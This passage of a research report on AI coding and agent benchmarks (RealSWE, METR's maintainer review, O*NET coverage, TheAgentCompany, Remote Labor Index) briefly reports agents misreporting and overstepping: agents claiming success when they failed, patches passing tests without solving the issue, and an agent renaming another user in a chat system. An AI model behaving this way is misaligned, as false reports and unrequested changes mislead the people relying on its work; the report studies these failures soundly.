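| Bug fixes: steps to reproduce the bug | 8.9% | 66.9% |
| Bug fixes: software versions and other details of the environment | 3.3% | 25.9% |
| New features: the reason for wanting the feature | 8.9% | 96.1% |

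Bare requests state the problem and add at most incidental detail, such as a link or a date. They made up 88% of the real requests but only 7% of the benchmark tasks. Most of the real requests were also casual in tone, while almost all the benchmark tasks were formal.

A bare request can still be long. The real requests averaged 1,427 characters, not far below the 1,672 of the benchmark with the shortest task descriptions in the comparison. People probably paste in long error messages or code and add a line of their own.

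### Rewriting SWE-bench issues as bare requests

Kim, Gwon and colleagues then rewrote 381 tasks from the two benchmarks to resemble the real requests. GPT-5.4 sorted the sentences in each description by the kind of information they contained. The researchers kept only the kinds they wanted to test, and GPT-5.4 rewrote those sentences in a casual style without changing code, error messages or file names. One complete request reads, "Add a `skip-checks` option to the `runserver` command." Each task kept its original project and hidden tests.

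Seven models attempted both versions three times each, with the same simple scaffold. Every model did worse on the bare requests, by between 4.0 and 8.0 percentage points and by 6.4 on average. For every seven tasks a model solved from the full description, it solved about six from the bare one. Scores fell more on bug fixes (9.1 points on average) than on new features (3.7 points).

The order of the models also changed slightly. MiMo V2.5 Pro moved from fourth place to second, overtaking Qwen3.7 Plus, but the two were only one point apart on the original tasks and half a point apart on the rewritten ones. A buyer would be wise to treat them as equal in both cases.

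Kim, Gwon and colleagues needed descriptions that contained every kind of information, so the 381 tasks aren't a random sample. The selected tasks were somewhat harder than the others. DeepSeek V4 Pro solved 53.9% of them from the original text, compared with 63.0% of the tasks left out.

### Which missing information mattered

To find out what caused the fall, they removed one kind of information at a time. The table gives the average for four models on the 192 bug fixes.

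| What the request contained | Resolve rate |
|---|---|
| Original description | 56.3% |
| All the same information, in a casual style | 56.2% |
| Without incidental details | 54.5% |
| Also without details of the environment | 55.2% |
| Also without steps to reproduce the bug | 54.4% |
| Also without the desired behaviour | 46.4% |

Changing the style made no difference on average. Removing three kinds of information lowered scores by less than two points in total. Then removing the desired behaviour lowered them by another eight points, a statistically significant drop for all four models.

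It makes sense that the desired behaviour matters so much, because an agent told only that a function crashes on an empty list has to guess whether the function should return zero, return nothing or show a clearer error message. Steps for reproducing the crash are less useful to an agent that can run the code and find them itself.

For new features, the reason behind the request had a smaller effect, 3.4 points on average, and only one model's loss was clearly larger than chance would explain. A feature request already describes what the software should do, so the model has less to guess.

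*Saving SWE-Bench*, by Garg, Steenhoek and Huang, also turns benchmark issues into messages like those developers send to agents. Kim, Gwon and colleagues point out that its rewrites change several properties of a request at once. A lower score could come from missing information, the wording or both, and each case would need a different remedy. The RealSWE results suggest that missing information is the main concern.

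*Asking What Matters* (Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig, 2026) used GPT-5 to remove one to three kinds of information from SWE-bench Verified issues. Across 700 rewritten versions, one agent's resolve rate fell from 43.8% to 23.7%. Details of the error appeared to matter most and descriptions of the expected behaviour less, but the estimates were too uncertain to rank them firmly.

The two results are compatible. Every version in RealSWE keeps the problem statement, including any description of what goes wrong, but Vijayvargiya and colleagues sometimes removed that description. An agent probably needs to know first what is broken and then what the user wants instead. The larger drop they found also makes sense if some of their requests barely identified the bug.

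### How far the rewritten requests resemble real ones

A language model followed the same rule for every rewritten task, so the bare versions never include the desired behaviour. A developer may leave it out when it is obvious and state it when it isn't, so the measured drop in performance could be too large. But the rewritten problem statements still come from people who had investigated a bug well enough to report it publicly. Many users would describe a bug less precisely, which could make the real drop larger.

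Another difficulty is that the hidden tests have the faults the audits found, and removing information can make an unfair test worse. For tasks from SWE-bench Pro, the rewriting started from a text that included Scale AI's list of requirements. An agent without this list might write code that a user would happily accept and still fail the tests. So part of the fall in scores may come from test requirements that don't reflect the user's needs.

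RealSWE also treats the first message as the whole request, though it usually starts a conversation. In the newer SWE-chat data, users corrected, rejected or interrupted the agent's work after about half of their messages, and only 59% of the code agents produced ended up in the users' saved changes. A developer may leave details out of the first message because adding "no, it should return zero" later takes a few seconds. The 6.4-point fall is therefore a better estimate for an agent working alone from one message than for one with a person watching.

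RealSWE also covers a narrower range of requests than real use does. Baumann and colleagues found that the most common specific purpose of a message was to understand existing code, at 18.2%, while creating new code and debugging each accounted for 12.1%. RealSWE includes only new code and debugging, because SWE-bench cannot grade an explanation.

An agent given a bare request could ask for the missing details, but RealSWE doesn't allow questions. Vijayvargiya and colleagues added a round of questions before the agent started work. When a small model they had trained for this asked the questions, the agent solved 36.8% of the tasks with incomplete descriptions, which is 88% of its success rate with full descriptions. The small model asked an average of three questions per task. GPT-5 did equally well but asked about five.

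That recovery is probably optimistic, because GPT-5 also played the user and could see the complete issue. A real user may not know the answer or may not reply until the next morning. Agents also have to decide to ask, and in SWE-chat, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification in only about 3% of turns.

RealSWE tested seven models, none of which was among the strongest available in 2026. A stronger model might infer the desired behaviour from the rest of the project, so its score might fall less. But a small fall would be hard to interpret if the original issue was in the model's training data, since the model could have memorised the information that the researchers removed. A fair test of the strongest models would need bare requests for tasks that couldn't have been in their training data.

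## Code reviewers' verdicts on solutions that pass the tests

RealSWE changed the task descriptions and kept SWE-bench's tests. In its March 2026 study, METR kept the original issues but asked project maintainers whether they would merge the agents' patches. After adjusting for inconsistent reviewing, METR estimated that maintainers would reject about half of the patches that passed the tests.

### How METR ran the review

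METR recruited four maintainers by cold email: two from scikit-learn, one from the documentation generator Sphinx, and one from the testing framework pytest. Their three projects supply 95 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. None of the four came from Django, which supplies 231 tasks by programmer Simon Willison's count.

The patches came from Epoch AI's runs of five models released between mid-2024 and September 2025. METR uploaded each patch to a private copy of the project on GitHub, with the code as it stood when the issue was open. The maintainers accepted each patch or requested changes, gave their main reason, and estimated how close the patch was to mergeable. METR didn't tell them who had written each patch, and it mixed in 47 gold patches, which the projects had merged years earlier.

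The maintainers saw 296 AI-written patches. Going by METR's counts for each model, 265 of these had passed the tests and 31 had failed. The main results treat every patch that failed the tests as one that a maintainer would reject.

Unlike in an ordinary review, the maintainers couldn't run the project's automated checks, so METR told them the patches had passed a grader built from tests. METR also asked them to overlook missing tests, because nobody had told the agents to write any. That made the review easier for the agents than a real one.

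### Adjusting for inconsistent reviewers

The maintainers accepted 68% of the human patches, although all of them had already been merged into the project. METR therefore divides each model's acceptance rate by 0.68. A model with a 34% acceptance rate gets an adjusted score of 50%.

On average, the five models' solutions passed the tests on about 56% of tasks, and maintainers would have merged their solutions to about 21%, a raw gap of 35 percentage points. Dividing 21% by 0.68 gives about 31%, which narrows the gap to roughly 25 points, or 24.2 in METR's more exact calculation.

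Dividing by 0.68 gives the right answer if reviewers accept 68% of the patches that deserve merging and none of the others. If they also accept one in ten of the others, a raw acceptance rate of 34% would correspond to 41%, not 50%, and the real gap would be larger than METR's. The 68% is also uncertain because it comes from 47 patches, and METR's margins of error don't include that uncertainty. Chance alone could put the true figure between about 55% and 81%, and the adjusted gap between about 18 and 30 points.

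Most of the rejected human patches were close to mergeable. On average, the maintainers judged the human patches to be 90% of the way there. METR also tried a looser standard, accepting any patch that the maintainer judged to be more than 80% of the way there. The raw gap was still 24 points, so strictness about final details can't explain all of it.

A maintainer's approval doesn't prove that a change works, either. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined 30 merged fixes that coding agents had written to make software faster. Nine of them either didn't significantly improve performance on the main workload or made it worse. Maintainers can miss faults that measurement would reveal, even though they can notice clumsy code that tests don't detect.

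### What the maintainers objected to

METR sorted the rejections into three main groups. In the first, the code worked but was verbose or ignored the project's conventions. In the second, the patch solved the issue but broke something else. In the third and most serious, the patch passed the tests without properly solving the issue.

The models failed in different ways. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests far more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more patches that passed without doing what the task required. Claude Opus 4 passed on nine more tasks than 3.7 Sonnet, but maintainers accepted almost no more of its patches, because those that would once have failed the tests now failed on code quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mainly on quality. GPT-5 passed the tests nearly as often as Sonnet 4.5, but maintainers judged its code considerably worse.

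METR also calculated each model's "time horizon", which is how long a person would need to complete tasks at which the model succeeds half the time.

| Model | Tasks passed, of 95 | Time horizon by the tests | Time horizon by the maintainers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 30 | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 51 | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 60 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
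| GPT-5 | 61 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 63 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

The exact horizon estimates are uncertain. The shortest time band in SWE-bench Verified is "under 15 minutes", so a two-minute horizon is an extrapolation. METR is confident only that the tests overstate the horizon by a lot.

### Full review of larger tasks

An earlier comparison gives some idea of the work needed to repair a patch that passes its tests. METR (2025) tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 tasks from two mature open-source projects, stdlib-js and Hypothesis. The human solutions changed more than 500 lines on average, compared with about 17 in the later study, and took the projects' own developers an average of 1.3 hours.

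The agent passed the human contributors' tests on 38% of attempts (±19 percentage points). METR's researchers then reviewed one attempt at each of 15 tasks, also counting missing tests and documentation as faults, and judged none of the attempts ready to merge.

| Problem | Share of the 11 patches that failed the tests | Share of the 4 patches that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Main function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
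| Too few tests | 91% | 100% |
| Documentation missing or poor | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting or similar errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other problems of code quality | 64% | 50% |

Apart from problems with the main functionality, the patches that passed had about as many problems as those that failed. Only four patches passed, so this is weak evidence, but it fits the idea that the tests measure one part of the job and provide little information about the rest.

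One task asked for a function that cuts text by visible characters, so that an emoji stored as several codes stays in one piece. The agent's function did the same thing as the human-written one, but the agent wrote its own code for counting characters when the project already had a function for that, and it added needless checks. It also fell short on tests, documentation and formatting. METR thought a person could fix all this in 15 minutes.

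METR estimated that the patches that passed the tests would take an average of 26 minutes to fix, about a third of the time a human took to do the whole task. An agent could therefore save a developer time even if its patch couldn't be merged as written, provided that instructing the agent and reading its code took less than the remaining 50 minutes or so. These figures are rough guesses by people who didn't maintain the projects.

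The "none of 15" result is also less bad than it sounds. Eleven of those patches had already failed the tests, and the other four all lacked adequate tests of their own, which METR told its 2026 reviewers to overlook. The two projects have hundreds of contributors and strict rules on documentation and style. A small company might well accept the same code for an internal tool.

### Is the gap getting wider?

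In the 2026 study, the adjusted acceptance rate rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the test score. METR calls this difference only suggestive. Its standard error is 5.5 points, so the true difference could be zero. The result also depends heavily on GPT-5. When METR kept only models that were the best available at their release, a group that excludes GPT-5, the difference fell to 4.1 points a year with a standard error of 12.1. The gap between the test score and the acceptance rate widened for Sphinx and pytest but seemed to narrow for scikit-learn.

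Even a solid finding would be easy to misread, because the gap in percentage points between the share of tasks passed and the share with patches maintainers would merge grows as scores rise. Suppose maintainers would merge 55% of passing patches from any model. The share of tasks passed rose from 32% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 66% with Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the gap would have grown from 14 to 30 points with no change in the quality of the passing patches.

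The blog post *Are LLMs not getting better?*, from Entropic Thoughts, re-analyses the acceptance rates and reaches the more dramatic conclusion that language models had not improved at programming for over a year. It compares three descriptions of the trend: a rising line, a single step up in late 2024, and no change. It fits each with one language model left out, then uses it to predict the missing result. The flat line predicted best, with a mean squared error of 0.0100, compared with 0.0117 for the step and 0.0129 for the rising line.

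That claim is far too strong for five data points. The typical errors are about 10.0, 10.8 and 11.4 percentage points, so the best-fitting line is only slightly ahead, and with so few points this kind of test tends to favour the simplest line. The re-analysis does show that METR's data can't establish steady progress in mergeable code during 2025, but the data can't rule it out either.

### One attempt, old issues and older models

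METR doesn't claim that agents can't pass review. Each agent had only one attempt. It could probably have fixed many of the style problems after a single comment, or avoided them if its instructions had included the project's conventions. METR tested only one scaffold and did little to improve its performance.

The age of the issues may have made the agents look worse, because a maintainer who recognised a human patch as part of the project would be more likely to accept it. That would raise the 68% baseline and lower every adjusted score. Without automated checks, reviewers might have missed faults or been more wary, so their absence could have raised or lowered scores. METR looked for signs that maintainers became harsher after seeing the same issue several times and found none.

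The most recent model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5. Scores on SWE-bench Verified have since passed 95%, but no one seems to have repeated the study with the models that achieved those scores.

The benchmark closest to a code reviewer's verdict is FrontierCode, from Cognition, which sells a coding agent called Devin. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) cites METR's work as a reason for building it. Maintainers of 36 open-source projects wrote down in advance what they would require of a solution, and tests and a language model check whether each solution meets those requirements. A solution scores zero if it misses a "blocker", a requirement that a maintainer would insist on before merging. Other solutions earn points for quality.

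The blockers can be hard to satisfy. In one task, Claude Opus 4.8 had to send all of a program's warnings through a new function. For multi-line warnings, it sent the first line through the function and printed the rest directly. The output was identical, but the solution failed because a later change to the function would have affected only the first line.

On Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 scored 45.5% and GPT-6 Astra 42.8%. No solution can earn more than full marks, so at least 45.5% of Opus 5.5's solutions must have cleared every blocker. Newer models evidently still miss maintainers' requirements fairly often. But these tasks are much larger than those in SWE-bench Verified, so the scores don't show whether the gap between passing tests and passing review has shrunk.

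*SWE-Gate* (2026) grades each repair with two sets of tests. The first set is ordinary tests, and the second checks requirements that maintainers had raised in code review, such as compatibility. Many repairs that passed the first set failed the second.

### Why METR and OpenAI disagree about unfair tests

METR assumed that maintainers would reject any patch the tests reject. OpenAI's audit casts doubt on this, since it found serious faults in 59.4% of the Verified tasks it examined. But when METR checked the assumption by showing maintainers 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, it found that the tests had rejected a valid patch on only one issue (3.7%).

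Much of the difference comes from how the samples were chosen. OpenAI audited only tasks that a capable model kept failing, where unfair tests are more likely. METR's patches came from a pilot and a later check. Unfair tests account for a smaller share of a weak model's failures. Claude 3.5 Sonnet failed about two-thirds of the tasks, probably mostly because its code was wrong.

In OpenAI's later audit of SWE-bench Pro, the share of broken tasks depends heavily on which tasks are counted. Engineers judged 87% of the suspicious tasks they examined to be broken, but the broken tasks make up only 34% of the public set.

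METR and OpenAI also counted different things. OpenAI counted tasks whose tests or descriptions were unfair, while METR counted patches that a maintainer would have merged despite the failed test. A patch that fails an unfair test may still be wrong, or it may be correct but too untidy to merge. Suppose a quarter of METR's 27 issues, about seven, had unfair tests, and half the patches for those seven worked. Maintainers accepted about 37% of the patches that passed the tests. At that rate, they would have accepted about one of the working patches, which matches METR's count.

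So the two results are compatible, but METR's check is too small to estimate the rate precisely. Even if the 27 issues had been a random sample, one case in 27 would be consistent with a true rate as high as 19%. Correcting for the observed rate of 3.7% hardly changes METR's results, but correcting for a rate of 19% would cut the adjusted gap from 24 points to about 12.

### Expert review of web tasks

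MiniWoB++ doesn't seem to have had any comparable review. The closest work on web agents is *AgentRewardBench* (2025), for which experts judged more than 1,300 attempts at web tasks. They recorded whether the agent succeeded, whether it caused side effects, and whether it repeated itself unnecessarily. Rule-based graders rejected many attempts that the experts considered valid, so some agents succeeded more often than their scores showed. METR's maintainers found the opposite problem in SWE-bench, where the tests accepted solutions that the maintainers rejected.

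In MiniWoB++, an expert would probably find more to criticise in the steps an agent takes than in the grader's verdict on the result. An agent that opens three other people's messages before finding Bob's can earn the same reward as one that opens Bob's first, though an employer might care about the difference.

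## How much of paid work the tasks cover

SWE-bench tests only one kind of work. Researchers can estimate how much of paid work a benchmark covers by matching its tasks to a list of what people do in their jobs. The research project *AI Agents for Human Work*, which published its results in March 2026, matched 72,342 tasks from 43 agent benchmarks to O*NET, a list that covers 1,016 occupations.

### How the matching worked

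The researchers sorted work by domain and by skill. Domains are O*NET's job families, such as management or legal work. Skills are what O*NET calls work activities, such as getting information or working with computers. A language model read benchmark tasks and assigned each one to the domains and skills it involved, often more than one of each. For most of the larger benchmarks, it labeled a sample in batches until new batches stopped adding categories.

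Three graduate students then checked up to 20 tasks from each benchmark. They agreed with the model's domain labels 92% of the time and its skill labels 93% of the time. Many of the disagreements came from vague tasks. Building a music recommendation system, for example, could belong to media because of its subject or to computing because it requires programming.

This check is reassuring but not very strict. The students graded answers the model had already given, and people tend to accept a plausible answer they might not have chosen themselves. The students also came from the researchers' own institution and did not work in the occupations concerned.

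### What the SWE-bench figures mean

For each benchmark, the researchers calculated

coverage = 100% × (categories with at least one matching task) / (all categories)

SWE-bench covers 13.0% of domains and 17.1% of skills. O*NET has 23 job families and 41 work activities, so these percentages correspond to 3 families (3/23) and 7 activities (7/41). These counts are inferred from the percentages, which are not enough to identify the families and activities covered.

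Even for software developers, the occupation it resembles most, SWE-bench covers at most seven of the 18 work activities listed by O*NET OnLine, or 39%. The 18 include scheduling, giving advice and maintaining relationships with colleagues.

Coverage also overstates breadth, because a single matching task counts a whole category as covered. For example, a benchmark with 499 Python bugs and one contract to edit would count as covering legal work. *Who Delegates to AI?* (2026), a study of the instructions people write for agents, reports 18,797 task descriptions in O*NET, or about 800 per job family.

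One task can also count towards several categories. In the 43 benchmarks, 77.1% of tasks matched more than one domain, and 32.6% required four or more skills. Two well-chosen tasks could therefore, in principle, produce SWE-bench's coverage of 3 domains and 7 skills. Labelling errors also inflate coverage, since one mislabelled task can add a family that the benchmark doesn't cover.

The formula also gives every job family the same weight. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Major occupational groups as a percentage of total employment, May 2025* (2026), office and administrative support accounts for 11.4% of US employment, and farming, fishing and forestry for 0.3%. Including either family would add 4.3 points to a benchmark's coverage. So covering 13.0% of domains doesn't mean covering 13.0% of jobs, and it is even weaker evidence that an agent with a perfect score could do 13.0%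 of the work.

### Broader benchmarks and SWE-bench Pro

A better sign of variety is how soon a benchmark runs out of new kinds of work. The researchers shuffled each sample 500 times and counted how many tasks they had to read before their stopping rule applied. The table compares SWE-bench with its successor, with TheAgentCompany's simulated software firm, and with GDPval, an OpenAI benchmark of professional tasks from many fields.

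| Benchmark | Tasks in the sample | Average number read before stopping |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | 300 | 90 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 300 | 151 |
| TheAgentCompany | 175 | all 175 |
| GDPval | 220 | all 220 |

After about 90 tasks, further SWE-bench tasks added little new. SWE-bench Pro took more tasks to reach that point, so its tasks seem more varied, although all of them are still software engineering. TheAgentCompany and GDPval ran out of tasks before the stopping rule took effect. The researchers also highlight that individual tasks in these two benchmarks combine more domains and skills than those in automatically generated benchmarks usually do.

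Because the researchers stopped sampling early, they may have missed some categories. They estimate that they found about 80% of SWE-bench's domains and 70% of its skills. If those estimates refer to the same broad categories as the coverage figures, the whole benchmark would cover about 4 job families and 10 skills, still a small part of the labour market.

### Why MiniWoB++ has no coverage figure

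MiniWoB++ is not one of the 43 benchmarks, so the study gives no figure for how much paid work it covers. Its omission doesn't show that its tasks are irrelevant to paid work.

MiniWoB++ might score higher on coverage than SWE-bench. A language model could reasonably match forwarding an email with office support and booking a flight with a travel agent's job, and one match is enough for a family to count as covered. The matching depends on what a task is about, not on whether it is as difficult or complicated as the real work. The researchers warn that a task can be relevant to a kind of work without being representative of it. A high coverage figure for MiniWoB++ would therefore not answer the complaint that its pages are toys.

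### Where the benchmarks cluster

Tasks across the 43 benchmarks are concentrated in programming and mathematics. *AI Agents for Human Work* puts 92.4% of US employment outside this area, leaving 7.6% inside it. The official share for computer and mathematical occupations was 3.4% in both May 2024 and May 2025. The paper may use a broader definition, but either figure is small compared with the area's share of benchmark tasks.

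The benchmarks leave out physical work, as one would expect of tests for software agents. Their neglect of management and law is harder to excuse, because much of that work already happens on computers. Management accounts for 7.2% of employment, more than twice the official share for computing. Legal occupations account for only 0.8%, but the researchers argue that both fields produce a disproportionate share of economic value. One likely reason is that legal arguments and decisions about staff are harder to grade automatically than code.

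Benchmarks also test skills unevenly. They concentrate on getting information and working with computers, to which the researchers attribute 3.1% and 2.4% of employment. If the shares for all 41 activities add up to 100%, the average is 2.4%, so these two activities are close to average in employment but get far more than their share of testing. Interacting with other people gets very little testing, although it is part of almost every job.

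### How software developers spend their time

SWE-bench doesn't cover most of a developer's week either. Other surveys help check the one Kumar and colleagues ran at Microsoft. *Developers' Experience with Generative AI Beyond Productivity Assessment* (2026) covers 21 developers at the software company SAP, who estimated how they spend a regular week. *Satisfaction and Performance of Software Developers during Enforced Work from Home* (2021) reproduces Meyer and colleagues' older estimate of a developer's typical day. *Knowledge Activation* (2026) collects several industry surveys, including one by the software company Atlassian.

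| Developers | Writing code | Debugging | Meetings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 484 at Microsoft, 2024 | 11% | 9% | 12%, including other communication |
| 21 at SAP | 29% | 14% | 17% |
| Meyer and colleagues' typical day | 17% | not given | 15% |
| 3,500 in six countries (Atlassian, 2025) | 16% | not given | not given |

Much of the variation probably comes from what the questions count as coding. The Microsoft survey split the week into 16 activities and counted only work on new features as coding, listing refactoring and writing tests separately. At the other extreme, one figure in *Knowledge Activation* puts coding at over 60% of developers' time, but it includes debugging and refactoring.

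If we count all debugging as SWE-bench-style work, that work takes up 9% to 14% of the week. This estimate could be too low, because SWE-bench also includes some feature requests, and fixing a bug involves writing code. It could also be too high, because the category in Kumar and colleagues' survey was "debugging during development", which suggests getting unfinished code to work rather than answering a stranger's bug report. Some of the work that starts with a bug report may instead fall under customer support tickets, which had their own category.

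Even if SWE-bench were very generously taken to represent all the time spent writing code, debugging and running tests, it would cover 53% of a programmer's week at SAP. According to *To Copilot and Beyond* (2026), the rest of the job includes complying with regulations, training new colleagues, reviewing changes and explaining technical decisions to people who aren't programmers.

AI tools are already changing these proportions. In the second of two surveys reported in *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (2026), 82% of developers said they spent less time writing code when they used an assistant. Of the six activities covered, only code review took more time than before. Debugging hardly changed, with an average rating of 2.84 on a scale where 3 means "about the same". These are developers' impressions rather than measured hours, but they suggest that the older surveys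 now overstate the time spent writing code.

### Can coding skill carry over to other work?

Low coverage would matter much less if agents that are good at software could use that skill to do jobs outside it. Ivanov, Rana and Prabhakaran (2026), in *Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?*, point out that office work takes place in software such as spreadsheets, databases and business applications. An agent that can write and run programs could in theory operate all of them. *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025) found agents working this way, writing programs for tasks that people do with visual tools.

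AI agents could also affect work indirectly, an argument I find more persuasive. Online booking took over the ticketing that travel agents used to do, but a study like this one would classify building a booking website as computing work. A task's job family shows who does the task now, but the finished product may replace work in a different occupation. If AI agents make software much cheaper to build, the effects could reach many occupations that no benchmark covers.

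Some paid work can't be done by using a web interface or writing code. About a third of US employment is in food preparation, transport, production, construction, repair, cleaning and farming, where much of the work is physical. Software can do some tasks in these occupations, such as scheduling a roofer's jobs, but not physical ones such as laying tiles.

For office work, the argument needs evidence that agents that are better at coding are also better at other jobs. Usage data can't provide this. *Who Delegates to AI?* compared "skill files" on GitHub, which are reusable instructions for agents, with O*NET and found that they span nearly the full range of occupations. But technically sophisticated early adopters wrote most of the files. A file also shows that somebody wanted an agent to do a task, not that the agent did it well.

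Performance tests are more informative. *Mind the Gap* (2026) gave models an exam on office software. Coding agents scored 68.8%, while models limited to a single turn scored 36.6%, mostly because their code crashed before producing any output. Running and repairing code, which SWE-bench also rewards, evidently helps with documents and spreadsheets. But many of the best models' remaining mistakes came from not knowing how office software works, and fixing Python bugs is unlikely to teach them that.

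Ivanov and colleagues tested the argument on a fictional company's business system, which held its orders, stock and staff records. The agent had a command line, a login and a few examples of how the system stores data. In one task, two customers wanted 70 chairs between them, with different deadlines and budgets, and the agent had to arrange the stock and manufacturing while keeping a profit margin of at least 25%. A program then checked the company's database.

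With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the agent scored above 80% on ten easy scenarios, such as creating a sales order or choosing the cheapest supplier. This is impressive for an agent with almost no documentation, and supports the idea that coding skill carries over to simple office tasks. Performance broke down as the researchers added more decisions and rules. When told to buy only from American suppliers, the agent wrote code that looked for words like "American" and "Northern" in the suppliers' names, although the system recorded each supplier's country.

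The agent almost always reported success, even when it had failed. Ivanov and colleagues blame a difference in feedback. A faulty program produces an error message that the agent can act on, but the business system accepts an order from the wrong supplier without any warning. If they are right, much other work lacks some of the feedback that makes agents good at programming. Their study covered only 20 scenarios. It used models from 2025, and newer models may get further before they fail.

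The most direct test would be to train a model on software tasks alone and see whether it improves at office work. *Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering* (2026) tested the reverse. A model trained on 363 office tasks, such as editing documents and arranging calendars, got better at software engineering even though its training included none. Both kinds of work require keeping track of a long task as things change, so that ability may have carried over, rather than coding skill itself.

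Of the experiments that Ivanov and colleagues cite, one gives the argument some support. Adding code to a model's early training data raised its results on tests of reasoning in ordinary language by up to 8.2%. But such tests are very different from accounting work. Stronger evidence would come from training two copies of a model for equally long, one on software issues and the other on something else, and comparing them on management, legal and administrative tasks.

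## Scores on benchmarks built from broader work tasks

Another way to test whether coding skill carries over is to give capable coding agents a wider range of work. Several benchmarks now use tasks that are longer, more varied or less clearly specified than those in MiniWoB++ and SWE-bench. Their tasks and grading differ so much that 40% on one can be a better result than 70% on another.

### A simulated software firm

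To choose the tasks for TheAgentCompany, Xu and colleagues estimated the value of the work in each large US occupation by multiplying its number of workers by their median salary. They looked at the occupations with the highest totals, but dropped registered nurses because so much of nursing is physical. They set the tasks in a software firm, which also needs managers and finance staff, so they could cover several of the other occupations at once. Of the 175 tasks, 69 are in software engineering, 29 in human resources, 28 in project management, 15 in administration, 14 in data science and 12 in finance.

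The agent works as an employee of the firm. It has a browser, a code editor, a command line and access to four internal websites for code, documents, project planning and chat. Claude 3.5 Sonnet simulates the agent's colleagues, each of whom has a name, a role and a list of responsibilities. In one finance task, the agent has to fill in part of a US tax form. Most of the figures are in the firm's files, but two of the questions are ambiguous, and the agent has to ask the finance director about them in the chat, whereas SWE-bench and MiniWoB++ have no simulated colleagues to consult.

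Each task has checkpoints worth a set number of points. Simple programs check most of them, and a language model helps to grade 51 of the tasks. The score for a task is

partial completion score = 0.5 × (points earned / points available) + 0.5 × *F*

where *F* is 1 if the agent passes every checkpoint and 0 otherwise. Xu and colleagues illustrate it with a task in which the agent manages a sprint, a short planned period of work on a database project:

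| Checkpoint | Points earned |
|---|---|
| Move unfinished issues to the next sprint | 2 of 2 |
| Notify the people responsible for them | 1 of 1 |
| Download the code and measure how much of it the tests cover | 1 of 2 |
| Write a summary report and share it | 0 of 2 |
| Revise the report after the project manager's comments | 0 of 1 |

The agent earned 4 of the 8 points, so its score is 0.5 × 4/8, or 0.25. With 7 points it would have scored 0.44, and with all 8 it would have scored 1, since completing the task adds 0.5. The last point is worth more than the first seven together because an employer usually needs the whole task done.

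The best agent in the 2025 results, which used Gemini 2.5 Pro, completed 30.3% of the tasks, at a cost of about $4 each. Its average partial score was 39.3%. The formula implies that it earned 48% of the points on an average task but only 26% on an average task that it failed, so most of its failures were not near misses.

These models are now far behind the best, so the 30.3% is mainly of historical interest, but the differences between departments are more useful. Agents did better at software engineering than at administration, finance or data science, where many models completed no tasks, although most people would find the paperwork easier than the programming. Xu and colleagues suggest that developers have concentrated on coding, partly because of prominent benchmarks like SWE-bench and partly because so much code is public, while companies keep their paperwork private. If they are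 right, SWE-bench has helped to make agents better at software than at other work, and a high score on it was a poor guide to how well they would do in the other departments.

Some of the failures had little to do with professional skill. One agent asked a colleague, Alex, whom it should introduce itself to next. Alex suggested Chen Xinyi, and the agent ended the task without contacting her. Another agent couldn't find the right person in the chat system, so it renamed a different user to match. Several agents got stuck on a welcome message because they failed to click the "x" that closes it. MiniWoB++ tests almost exactly this skill, so narrow tests can be relevant to office work even when their scores don't predict how much of that work an agent can do.

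### Larger websites and business software

A MiniWoB++ task usually takes place on one small page. WebArena's self-hosted sites are complete web applications, so an agent has to work out where in the application to go before it can click the right button. TheAgentCompany copied WebArena's use of complete, self-hosted applications for its internal sites.

WebArena's websites are more realistic than its selection of tasks. According to Xu and colleagues, its designers based the kinds of tasks on records of their own research team's online activity. This favours tasks that computer science academics do, and Xu and colleagues mark WebArena, like MiniWoB++, as having no association with real occupations. WorkArena is more closely tied to real occupations because its tasks take place in ServiceNow's business software, but researchers can't host that software themselves.

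The best model in Lù and Reddy's tests completed about half of WebArena's tasks and two-fifths of WorkArena's longer tasks. Newer models have scored higher on other tests of computer use. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of desktop work, taking roughly 40 minutes a task. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% and took nearly twice as long.

Agents still found business software difficult in the summer of 2026. Artificial Analysis (2026) ran a version of EnterpriseOps-Gym, which has agents carry out long procedures in company software for human resources, customer service and six other areas. The grader checks only the final state of the databases. Claude Fable 5 came first with 51%. At about the same time, Claude Mythos 5 scored 95.5% on SWE-bench Verified. Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model with different safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude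 Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

### Freelance projects that clients paid for

The Remote Labor Index uses work that somebody has already bought. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* lists architecture, graphic design, video, audio, data analysis and web apps among the index's fields. The Decoder reports that the index's 240 projects came from 358 verified freelancers and were worth $144,000 in total, an average of $600 each.

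Human graders compare every result with what the paid professional delivered. The automation rate is the share of projects in which they judge the agent's work to be at least as good and acceptable to a paying client, with no partial credit.

| Date | Agent | Automation rate | Projects, of 240 |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Best agent at launch | 2.5% | 6 |
| Mid-2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 16.1% | about 39 |
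| November 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra | about 21% each | about 50 |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | about 99 |

When the index appeared, the best agents could already solve about three-quarters of SWE-bench Verified. That score was far too high to be a good measure of how much digital work agents could do. A year later, Verified scores no longer showed how much agents were improving. They have been close to the ceiling since June 2026, and the best automation rate has more than doubled since then.

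Freelance projects are probably easier to hand over than most work, because a client who posts one online has already separated it from the rest of the business, described it and priced it. The 41.3% is therefore better evidence about freelancers' commissions than about salaried jobs. It is also a share of projects rather than of money, so an agent that reached it by completing only the cheaper projects would earn much less than 41.3% of the $144,000.

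### When someone else has found the files

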